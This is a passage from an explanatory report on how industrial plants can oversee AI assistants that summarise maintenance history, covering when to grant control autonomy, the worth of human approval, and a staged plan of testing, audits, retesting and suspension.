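Ahmed Wafi of Schneider Electric would eventually let AI do more than advise. He told POWER that roughly 40% of plant operators will retire by the end of the decade and take their knowledge of the equipment with them. Under his plan, AI would only advise until a team trusted its results enough to let it run one control loop by itself, and then perhaps another.

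The strongest argument for letting AI act without human approval is that plants already depend on automation that does so. CISA and its partners give programmed control routines and a class of safety systems as examples. People would be too slow for some of this work. A control loop that holds a pressure steady also repeats the same task thousands of times, so engineers can measure its performance and set physical limits on what it may do. Handing over one loop at a time limits the damage if they are wrong. A well-tested loop may also be safer than a tired operator who accepts every suggestion.

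Wafi says one national oil company used Schneider's AI to cut process trips (unplanned shutdowns) in a separation unit by 25%, but this is a vendor's account of one customer. Cody Falcon of ABB, which also sells automation, told POWER that the technology is ready and trust is the obstacle. But he thinks a fully autonomous facility is at least five years away, and he places about 80% of ABB's clients at level one or two on a scale from zero to five.

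Trust is a poor test of readiness, because people can trust a system that is wrong, as most of the physicians in Biro's simulation did. A plant should base its decision to hand over a control loop on measurements of how the loop behaves, including when sensors fail, and the operators' confidence should come from those results.

The argument is also much weaker for maintenance decisions than for control loops. A plant may decide on the bearing in pump 2B only once or twice a year, the circumstances differ each time, and a bad decision can take months to show. Software that controls pressure well is not evidence that a language model can judge a lapsed evaluation. Wafi mainly discusses software that combines operators' knowledge with physical models and data, so he could want more automatic control and still want a history assistant kept away from the equipment.

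### Whether approval is a real decision

The three positions disagree most about how much an approval is worth. Those who would limit the assistant to summarising history doubt that approval catches enough errors, while those who would let it give advice rely on approval permanently. Wafi's plan needs approval for a limited period, during which the reviews are supposed to show whether the software should be given more autonomy.

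An approval is a decision only if the engineer has the evidence, enough time to examine it, and a practical way to refuse. Time is the easiest of these to calculate:

share she can check = time available ÷ (number of recommendations × time to check each one)

Suppose an engineer has two hours to deal with 40 recommendations, and opening the records behind each takes ten minutes. She can check 12 of the 40, and must either approve the other 28 without checking or leave them waiting. If her manager treats waiting items as a backlog, she will probably approve them.

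Even ten minutes each may not be enough. The physicians in the Pakistani trial had an average of 12.5 minutes per case, and flawed advice still lowered their scores. But they all had the same amount of time, so the trial can't show how much worse a hurried reviewer would do.

Unchecked approvals are a particular problem for gradual automation. Suppose an engineer receives 40 recommendations, checks 12, rejects one of those and approves everything else. Her recorded agreement rate is 39 out of 40, or 97.5%, which looks like good evidence for letting the software act alone. But she agreed with only 11 of the 12 she checked, or about 92%. If the other 28 were similar, she approved two or three bad ones. If the plant removed human review because of the 97.5% figure, it would be relying mostly on approvals of recommendations she hadn't checked.

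An engineer who spends an hour on one deferral, with the records open and the option of asking for a new reading, is in a much better position to make a real decision, even if she starts from a recommendation. "Human in the loop" describes both situations, so a plant should look at its engineers' workload before relying on their approval.

For equipment with a safety function, the evidence favours limiting the assistant to quoting records and noting gaps. It could also draft the clerical parts of a work order if a person fills in everything that needs judgement. Recommendations are easier to defend for equipment whose failure would only cost money, because a better average result can make up for an occasional bad one. A plant that wants automatic control should treat it as a separate project with its own tests, and shouldn't count years of good summaries as evidence for it.

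This limit gives up some useful advice, and the case for it would weaken if experiments showed that maintenance engineers reliably reject bad recommendations.

### Rankings, defaults and omissions

An assistant can steer an engineer without recommending anything, so a ban on recommendations isn't enough.

Rankings are hard to avoid because every list, including a page of search results, has an order. According to the European Commission, scoring, ranking or labelling information as "useful" or "less useful" doesn't qualify for another of the Act's exemptions, the one for narrow procedural tasks. A sensible compromise is to sort by a rule that people chose and the engineer can see, such as the expiry date of each approval. She can predict what that rule will do and change it, but she can't do either when a model gives pump 2B an urgency score of 72.

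A rule for sorting records can mislead engineers even when they can see it. A list sorted by health score would have put the North Hyde transformer well below the worst-scoring transformers, because the score left out the part that failed. The display should therefore state what the rule leaves out.

Defaults are easier to overlook. When D-131 is about to expire in October 2025, the assistant might open a renewal form with the new expiry date set to 31 October 2026 and the reason filled in as "see D-131". It has recommended nothing, but renewing the deferral now takes one click, while replacing the bearing means finding a spare and arranging an outage. The data-labelling experiment showed that people are less likely to correct a suggestion when doing so takes extra work. The assistant can safely fill in the pump's number and the related order, but it should leave the reason, conditions and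 expiry date empty.

Omissions are the most difficult to detect, because every sentence in the summary may be true. A filter that looks for words such as "recommend" won't detect that a summary about hot bearings has left out the bearing that failed. A better test is whether a competent engineer might decide differently if she saw the missing fact. Whatever the model writes, ordinary software should display the facts that predictably meet this test, such as earlier failures of the same part, lapsed approvals and missed readings.

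The EU's exemptions are also difficult to apply here, because they are meant for systems that don't materially influence the outcome of a decision. Read literally, they would exclude any history assistant worth buying, since a plant wants the engineer to decide differently when she learns that the readings stopped in June. The Commission's distinction between organising information and assessing it is more workable, because an assistant can change a decision by showing the engineer a fact while still leaving her to work out what it means.

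### Questions during a live fault

Suppose the vibration alarm on pump 2B goes off with a reading of 7.4 mm/s, and an operator asks the assistant whether the pump has ever run at this level before. He has asked about history, but he has only minutes to act and will probably treat the answer as advice. Even a correct answer, such as "no earlier reading above 6.4 mm/s found", doesn't tell him whether to stop the pump. If the assistant added that the bearing had gone quiet after greasing in August 2024, he might leave the pump running because of a log entry that could be about pump 2A.

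The assistant could also usefully tell the operator that the pump has passed the limit in EV-212. If the plant blocked the assistant during faults, he might never find out. But the evaluation has expired, and records copied the night before can't show whether pump 2A is ready to take over.

The safest compromise is probably to give control-room accounts only quotations, with no summary or conclusion. For this alarm, the screen might show "above 7.1, replace the bearing at once (EV-212, expired 31 October 2024)", with the age of the copied records beside it. It should also direct the operator to the alarm procedure and current permits, which take priority over the history. The plant should apply this restriction by account, because a model can't reliably tell from a question whether a fault is happening now.

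An engineer supporting the crew from another room could use the full assistant, open the records and pass on only what she has checked. The operator would also have less to read while he deals with alarms. CISA and its partners warn that AI errors can distract operators and lead to further mistakes. A long summary could have a similar effect even if it were accurate.

An assistant sold for use during live faults may also be closer to the EU's high-risk class, since the Commission's examples include a tool that supports decisions on shutting down parts of a grid. The same software would be further from that class if it were sold for planning outages.

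If 7.1 is still the right limit, somebody at the plant should add it to the alarm procedure beforehand. That would remove part of the problem, because the operator could find the limit without asking the assistant.

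## The evidence and review a deployment needs

A plant that limits its assistant to quoting records and noting gaps still has to measure how often the assistant gets either wrong, and keep checking after engineers start relying on it. Published guidance and medical trials offer a method for much of this work. The plant has to infer the rest from experiments on human reviewers.

| Step | What the plant does | Basis |
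| --- | --- | --- |
| Written claim | States the assistant's uses, exclusions and acceptable error rate | Published nuclear research |
| Closed cases | Compares summaries with facts that engineers listed beforehand | Published guidance for testing outside live use, medical studies for the lists |
| Planted errors | Measures how many errors the plant's own reviewers catch | Inferred from experiments on doctors |
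| Silent trial | Runs the assistant on live cases but hides the results from the people deciding | Published practice in medicine |
| Limited release | Lets a few engineers use it, with stopping rules agreed in advance | Published proposal for regulated software |
| Review in use | Varies the checks with the consequences of a mistake | Published principle, inferred checks |
| Retesting and suspension | Repeats tests after changes and withdraws the tool if it does badly | Published guidance, inferred numbers |

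Nobody acts on a summary until the limited release, so a bad assistant can do little harm before then.

### The written claim

*Characterisation of safety of AI technologies and AI framework* (2026), which the consultancy Adelard wrote for Britain's nuclear regulator, ONR, points out that an AI component will get some inputs wrong and will therefore fail any requirement written in absolute terms. A requirement has to state which inputs the AI should handle and what performance is acceptable, and it can treat some errors as worse than others. For an assistant that summarises maintenance history, missing a lapsed approval is worse than flagging an approval as lapsed when somebody has already renewed it.

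A claim for the plant with pump 2B might read:

> The assistant finds and quotes approvals, reasons, conditions and expiry dates for planned maintenance decisions. It searches the vibration database, and work orders, deferrals and evaluations from 2005 onwards, but not records that contractors hold. Before review, fewer than 1 summary in 100 contains a consequential error. Staff do not use the assistant during live faults or to decide whether equipment is operable.

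The exclusion of contractors' records tells the engineer where the pump's missing readings might be.

The claim also needs a comparison with simpler tools. Under British nuclear rules, operators must reduce risks as far as is reasonably practicable. Adelard argues that an operator has to show that AI is preferable to conventional software, not merely that its outputs are harmless, since a random number generator's outputs could be harmless too. The plant should therefore run the same test cases through an ordinary keyword search and an automatic list of lapsed approvals and overdue readings. If the list finds nearly everything that matters, the plant doesn't need a language model.

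Standards add only a few concrete requirements so far. ONR's *Regulatory sandboxing* (2026) reports on a project in which regulators and nuclear companies examined two proposed uses of AI. It says that good practice is still emerging and that, for now, the evidence should be defined separately for each application, in proportion to its role and risk. In the United States, *Trustworthy AI in Critical Infrastructure Profile* (Sheh and Stanley, 2026) outlines guidance that the standards agency NIST plans to write for operators. As of April, the guidance was a concept note with nothing specific enough to test an assistant against. CISA and its partners say that international AI standards mostly suit business computing rather than operational technology. This is less of a problem for an assistant on the business network.

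The most useful requirements, from Adelard and ONR, include test data that the developers haven't used, version control, and a decision after every change about what to retest.

### Closed cases from the site

The plant can start by testing the assistant on decisions its engineers have already made. CISA and its partners want operators to test AI on separate infrastructure before moving it into production. They also warn against exposing production data in a test environment, so a test copy of old records needs the same protection as the originals.

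For each case, an engineer reads the file and lists the facts a summary must contain. She does this before she sees any summary, because a fluent one could influence her view of what mattered. A second engineer should list the facts separately for some cases. If their lists differ widely, the plant has to decide what it expects of a summary before it can grade one.

The test file must stop at the date of the decision. Suppose the plant tests the assistant on the October 2024 extension for pump 2B, whose bearing later failed. The failure report would probably mention the missing readings, so an assistant that could read it would seem to notice a gap that somebody else had found. Records that staff edited later cause the same problem, so the test must use the versions that existed on the decision date.

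A random sample of past decisions is better for estimating the error rate than cases suggested by engineers, who will tend to pick memorable ones. The plant also needs a separate set of hard cases, with lapsed approvals, similar pump names, missing readings and reasons left blank. Adelard allows for test data that concentrates on particular concerns like these. The assistant will probably make more errors on the hard cases, so the plant shouldn't include them when it calculates the error rate.

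A person has to check each summary against the list. Adelard sees this as a general limit on testing language models, because manual review is impractical on a large scale.

### What a clean test can show

Suppose the assistant makes no consequential error in n representative cases. The highest error rate that is still plausible at 95% confidence is the value of p that solves:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

For small error rates, p is very close to 3 ÷ n.

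| Cases without a consequential error | The true rate could still be about | Errors that would mean in 5,000 summaries |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 100 | 3% | 150 |
| 300 | 1% | 50 |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 5 |

These are upper limits, so an assistant that passes 300 cases may have a true rate well below 1%, but the plant can't tell from the test. If it takes an hour to read a file and list its facts, 300 cases take 300 hours, which a large operator can manage, but 3,000 would take one engineer well over a year. Few sites will be able to demonstrate a rate of 0.1% before release, and a supplier who claims that rate should be able to produce thousands of test cases.

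The 50 to 100 work orders that Raj suggested for testing Plant Memory are enough to find common faults, but even with a perfect score on 100, the true error rate could still be 3%.

Requiring a perfect score on 300 cases is also a fairly crude rule. An assistant with a true error rate of 0.1% would fail about 26% of the time, and one with a rate of 0.5% would pass about 22% of the time. The plant could allow one error, but it would then need about 470 cases to support the same 1% limit. It has to choose the rule in advance, because the calculation no longer holds if it keeps adding cases until the result looks good. The supplier also cannot correct an error and then count the same cases as a clean test, because the correction may work only for those cases.

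The calculation treats the cases as independent. They would not be if the 300 cases covered only 60 pumps, with five decisions each, and the assistant tended to get all five right or all five wrong. With a correlation of 0.5 between decisions about the same pump, the correction used earlier for DiagnosticIQ makes the 300 cases equivalent to 100 independent ones, and the upper limit rises from 1% to 3%.

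Running the same case several times doesn't solve this, because 100 cases run three times are still 100 cases. It is still worth doing, because three runs of each case would reveal some of the variation in the assistant's output. Adelard states that AI components, like other software, give the same output whenever they receive the same input, but this is often untrue of language models because of their built-in randomness.

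### Planted errors

The plant can use the closed cases to test the assistant. It can test the reviewers separately by putting deliberate errors into some of the summaries and asking engineers to review them as they normally would.

If reviewers catch 28 of 40 planted errors, they have caught 70%, but with so small a sample the true catch rate could be from about 55% to 82% (95% confidence). If 50 of the year's summaries contained a consequential error, reviewers might miss as few as nine or as many as 23. With 160 planted errors and the same 70% result, the range for the catch rate would narrow to about 62% to 77%.

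The plant should report omissions separately. Suppose 20 of the 40 errors are false statements, of which reviewers catch 19, and the other 20 are omissions, of which they catch nine. The overall rate is still 70%, but the rate for omissions is only 45%, and with so few omissions in the sample, the true rate could be anywhere from 26% to 66%. A manager who saw only the 70% might think the reviewers were reasonably good at catching both.

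Reviewers will probably do better in the test than in their normal work, because they know about it and may become suspicious if every second summary contains an error. Spreading 40 errors across 400 summaries would be more realistic, but at 20 minutes a review it would take about 133 hours. The plant should use only closed cases, because somebody could forget to remove a planted error from a live one.

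### A silent trial

Testing on old cases can't show how the assistant handles records that arrive late or a database that is down for maintenance. Medical researchers address this with silent trials. *STEP* (2026), which covers AI for examining tissue samples, describes a silent trial as running a system on live data in its intended setting, without changing it during the trial or letting clinicians see its output. *STEP* cites a review that found 75 such evaluations of medical AI in 16 countries, so the method is well established in medicine.

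At the plant, engineers would search the records and make their decisions as usual. The assistant would summarise the same cases on the same days, and nobody involved in the decisions would see the summaries. Afterwards, another engineer would compare the summaries with what the engineers had found.

A trial that compares the assistant with engineers working without it would measure how often those engineers miss important facts. Suppose the trial covers 200 decisions. In eight of them, the engineer missed a consequential fact that the assistant found, and in four, the assistant missed one that the engineer found. The assistant looks twice as good, but if the two were equally good, a split at least this uneven would happen about 39% of the time. The plant would need more cases before it claimed an improvement. It should also have someone search the full file for a sample of the 200 decisions,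 because the comparison can't reveal facts that both the engineer and the assistant missed.

A silent trial creates a problem if the assistant finds something serious. If its hidden summary for pump 2B mentions eight missing readings, the plant can't reasonably leave the pump running for three months to protect an experiment. An engineer who isn't involved in the decision could read each day's summaries, check anything alarming against the records, and file a condition report if it is true. The trial would then be slightly less silent, and the plant would have to mark those cases before comparing results, but these seem like small drawbacks.

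A silent trial can't show what happens when people use the tool. *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (2025) describes an assistant called AI Consult at Penda, a group of clinics. Penda ran it silently for one group of clinicians and showed its alerts to another, to compare them. The researchers found that slow systems were stopping many clinicians from getting feedback in time. They learned this only by watching clinicians at work, as testing before deployment hadn't revealed it. An engineer planning an outage can wait longer for a summary than a doctor with a patient can, but she may stop opening the linked records if the assistant is too slow.

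### Limited release

The plant can then let a few engineers use the assistant for real decisions, starting with equipment whose failure would only cost money. *Risk-based test framework for LLM features in regulated software* (2026) recommends that features that directly influence what users do have limited rollouts, with careful monitoring and predefined stopping criteria. ONR says extra protective measures may be appropriate during commissioning and early operation, until the operator understands the risks. For a history assistant, these measures could include a second search of the records for every decision.

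Penda treated the first part of its rollout as an induction period, in which clinicians got used to AI Consult and their feedback was used to improve the prompts and alert thresholds. This was meant to prevent clinicians from getting so many alerts that they ignored them. A plant would probably need a similar period. But changing the prompt makes the assistant a somewhat different system from the one that passed the tests, so the plant should finish these changes and rerun the closed cases before it starts counting errors.

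### Review of everyday decisions

After release, an engineer who wants to extend the deferral for pump 2B first opens the decisive sources, meaning the records that would change her decision if the summary had misreported them. In this case they are the two deferral forms, the evaluation and the vibration database. She can probably skip the original work order, since nobody disputes what the job was.

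She then writes a reason in her own words, for example:

> EV-212 lapsed in October 2024 and I found no vibration reading after June. I do not support running until October 2025 without a new reading and a new evaluation.

The plant shouldn't accept "agree with summary" as a reason, because an engineer could write that without opening the records. Writing her own reason doesn't guarantee that she thinks about the decision, but it makes it harder to approve a summary just because it reads well. She signs the entry, and the manager who decides on the deferral sees her reason with the links to the records. This procedure is an inference from the finding that people make fewer errors when they feel personally accountable, and nobody appears to have tested it on maintenance summaries.

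For a decision with serious consequences, a second person should search the records and write down a conclusion before seeing the summary or the first engineer's reason, so that they don't repeat the summary's omissions. The IAEA already wants an independent review after a repair, and this check applies a similar idea to the decision made before the repair.

Adelard describes an arrangement that could suit the most serious cases. A person does the task without help, and the AI runs alongside and raises an alert if its answer differs. The engineer would read the whole file first, and the assistant would then point out any records she hadn't mentioned. This saves no time, but she keeps practising the search, and an omission by the assistant does no harm unless she has come to rely on it to catch her mistakes. Adelard warns of this overreliance, and expects the person to decide when the two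 disagree.

Each month, auditors check for omissions that these reviews missed. They draw a random sample of accepted summaries and read the full files to find missing facts that could have changed the decision. The sample has to include decisions that turned out well, since an omission may do no harm for years. Suppose they audit 25 summaries a month, or 300 a year, and find six consequential omissions. That is 2%, but the true rate could be between about 0.9% and 4.3%, or about 45 to 215 of the year's 5,000 summaries. The estimate is rough, but without the audit the plant would have almost no idea how many omissions its reviewers had accepted.

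### Whether checking cancels the time saved

For the most serious decisions, the plant gains very little from the assistant, because engineers must still read everything it read. The plant gains more on routine decisions, as long as it checks those more lightly.

Adelard wants human oversight to be proportionate to the risk if the AI fails. The table applies this principle to 5,000 decisions a year. All the figures are illustrative assumptions.

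| Consequence of a wrong decision | Decisions a year | Search by hand | Review with the assistant | Hours by hand | Hours with the assistant |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Low, such as the cost of a spare part | 4,000 | 20 minutes | 5 minutes, opening the latest approval | 1,333 | 333 |
| Medium, such as a day's lost production | 900 | 40 minutes | 20 minutes, opening all decisive sources | 600 | 300 |
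| High, such as loss of a safety function | 100 | 120 minutes | 20 minutes, plus 120 for a second person using the records | 200 | 233 |
| Audits | 300 | None | 60 minutes | 0 | 300 |
| Total | | | | 2,133 | 1,167 |

The plant saves 967 hours a year, or about 45%, nearly all of it on low-consequence decisions. If engineers also spent 20 minutes on each of these, the assistant would add about 33 hours a year. High-consequence decisions take longer than before, so the plant would have to justify using the assistant for them by what it adds to a manual search.

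The net saving would be smaller in the first year. On the assumptions above, the 300 closed cases take 300 hours, marking the summaries at ten minutes each takes another 50, the planted errors take 133, and comparing results in the silent trial takes perhaps 200. Together these would use up about 70% of a full year's saving, and the assistant won't be in full use for the whole year.

A small operator may never save as much time as it spends evaluating the assistant. A water company with a tenth as many decisions, in the same proportions, would save about 127 hours a year before subtracting audit time, but 300 audits would still take 300 hours. It could audit fewer cases and accept a less precise result, or share the test work with similar companies. An ordinary search tool might suit it better.

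The best answer to the objection is that many plants don't do the work by hand. *Evidence-Driven Reasoning for Industrial Maintenance Using Heterogeneous Data*, which describes IBM's Condition Insight, reports that under existing processes staff can regularly review only a small fraction of assets. If nobody would otherwise have looked at a pump's history, a summary that someone checks for five minutes is probably an improvement. It could still do harm if a manager treats a reassuring summary as a full review and cancels an inspection.

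Matching the checks to the consequences of a decision works only if the decision is classified correctly. The plant should base the class on its existing safety classification of the equipment and set it before anyone sees the summary. The assistant shouldn't choose the class, because an omission in its summary could then lower the level of checking meant to catch that omission. The model's stated confidence is also a poor guide. Adelard advises operators not to rely on confidence values during operation, because there is little evidence that they match the chance of being right. The existing classification can also be wrong, just as the North Hyde transformer's health score was wrong about its bushings, so auditors should sample low-consequence decisions as well.

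### Logs and error reports

An auditor who finds an omission needs to know whether it arose in the search or in the writing. A better search could help if the assistant never retrieved the vibration data, but not if it retrieved the data and the model didn't mention the gap.

The log of what the model received and wrote should include the time of each entry, as CISA and its partners recommend. It should also include the date of the copied data and the versions of the records, model and prompt. The plant should also log which sources the engineer opened. If nobody opens EV-212 before approving an extension, the check didn't happen, though opening it doesn't prove that anyone checked it properly.

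Engineers need an easy way to report an error in a summary, preferably through the condition reports they already file. Each report should lead to a search for other summaries with the same fault. If the assistant confused pumps 2A and 2B in March because of a change in the equipment register, it may have confused other pairs that month. The logs can show which decisions relied on those summaries, and somebody then has to tell the engineers who made those decisions.

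The supplier should also disclose any indication that its AI can give improper advice, as CISA and its partners want, and the plant can write this into the contract. The plant can't pass its responsibility on to the supplier, though. ONR says that a nuclear operator may give a supplier some governance tasks but remains legally accountable.

### Retesting after a change

*Risk-based test framework for LLM features in regulated software* explains why one successful trial isn't enough. Suppliers release new model versions, organisations adjust their prompts, and the documents change, which happens every day in a maintenance archive.

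Adelard and ONR differ on how much to retest after a change. Adelard writes that any change to the inputs of the training process is likely to require complete revalidation, because even the order of the training data can significantly affect the resulting model. ONR says that not every change requires complete revalidation, and wants an impact assessment to determine how much is needed. But ONR's project concerned AI for a single image-analysis task, which ONR notes is easier to validate than generative AI. ONR's report also isn't a formal regulatory position.

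Both approaches are useful for a history assistant. Adelard's stricter view is safer when the language model changes, because a new model may alter any summary and the DiagnosticIQ tests showed that an upgrade can make results worse. But a plant can't repeat the whole test whenever a technician adds a work order.

| Change | What to retest |
| --- | --- |
| New model, prompt or search method | All closed cases, including the hard ones |
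| New type of record, or a redesigned form | Cases that use it, and a sample of the others |
| New equipment names or abbreviations | Cases involving that equipment |
| New records of a familiar type | Nothing immediately, but auditors continue to sample |

Retesting takes much less time than the original test because the lists of facts already exist. At ten minutes a summary, 300 cases take 50 hours. But if the supplier sees the same cases each time, it may tune the assistant to them. The plant should keep some cases hidden and add new ones every year. It also needs a contract that bars the supplier from changing the model without notice.

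### Suspension and working without the tool

CISA and its partners want operators to set thresholds for going back to non-AI systems. Some of these thresholds need no statistics. The plant should suspend the assistant at once if it alters a record, if the model has changed without a retest, or if a consequential error has reached a signed decision about safety equipment. When the fault affects only one kind of record, the plant can block the assistant from using that kind and keep it running for the others.

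A threshold for ordinary errors should account for the errors that staff miss. Suppose the plant's limit is 1%, and it will suspend the assistant on the third consequential error in 600 summaries. If staff find every error, this rule works reasonably well. It suspends an assistant with a true error rate of 1% about 94% of the time, and one with a rate of 0.2% about 12% of the time. But if review and audit together find only half the errors, the plant will suspend the 1% assistant only about 58% of the time. A plant with poor reviewers would therefore tend to keep a bad assistant for longer, and could mistake its low error count for good performance.

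Suspending the assistant is realistic only if engineers can do the work without it. CISA and its partners ask operators to plan how to bypass or replace a failed AI system. For maintenance history, engineers need to keep their access to the original systems and know how to search them. The plant also needs enough people to do the reviews. If 30 pumps need review before an outage and each file takes two hours, the plant has to find 60 hours of staff time at a busy period. A manager who can't find those hours will be tempted to keep using an assistant that should be suspended.

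ONR expects safety cases to consider how reliance on AI could affect staff's skills, particularly where people still make the final decision. A plant could switch the assistant off for one week each quarter and have engineers make that week's decisions unaided. This would show how long the work takes without the assistant, and if the engineers struggled, that would be evidence that the plant had become too dependent on it.

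### AI text in the permanent record

An error in a summary can outlast the decision the summary was written for. Suppose a summary for pump 2B wrongly states that monthly vibration readings are continuing. In October 2025 an engineer pastes the sentence into a new deferral form, D-190, and a manager signs it. When someone asks about the pump again two years later, the assistant finds D-190 and quotes the false sentence accurately, with a working link.

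The false statement now has a source. A reviewer who opens the link will find the statement on a form signed by a manager, and a test that checks each statement against the records will count it as supported. If a later evaluation repeats the statement, the two records will seem to confirm each other, even though nobody took a reading.

The simplest protection is to store summaries in the log and keep them out of the permanent equipment history. The history then contains the engineer's own reason and links to the original documents. This is another argument for requiring her to write the reason herself.

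Staff will sometimes paste the assistant's summaries elsewhere, so each summary should carry a label showing that software wrote it, on what date, with which model and from which records. Raj's Plant Memory already labels each fact with its extraction method and marks any that a person later corrected. This works because the facts stay inside one system, but a sentence that someone copies into a work order can easily lose its label.

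The search software also has to act on the label. If it stores the label separately, the model may never receive it, as happened with the revoked policies in Shen and colleagues' tests. The label should therefore be part of the text itself. The assistant should never cite labelled text as evidence, but should follow the links to the original records and cite those. If there are none, as with the continuing readings, it should report that it found no source.

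The label should stay even after an engineer approves the text, because her approval shows only that she accepted the statement. If she goes to the pump and measures the vibration, the reading belongs in the vibration database, where a later summary can cite it.
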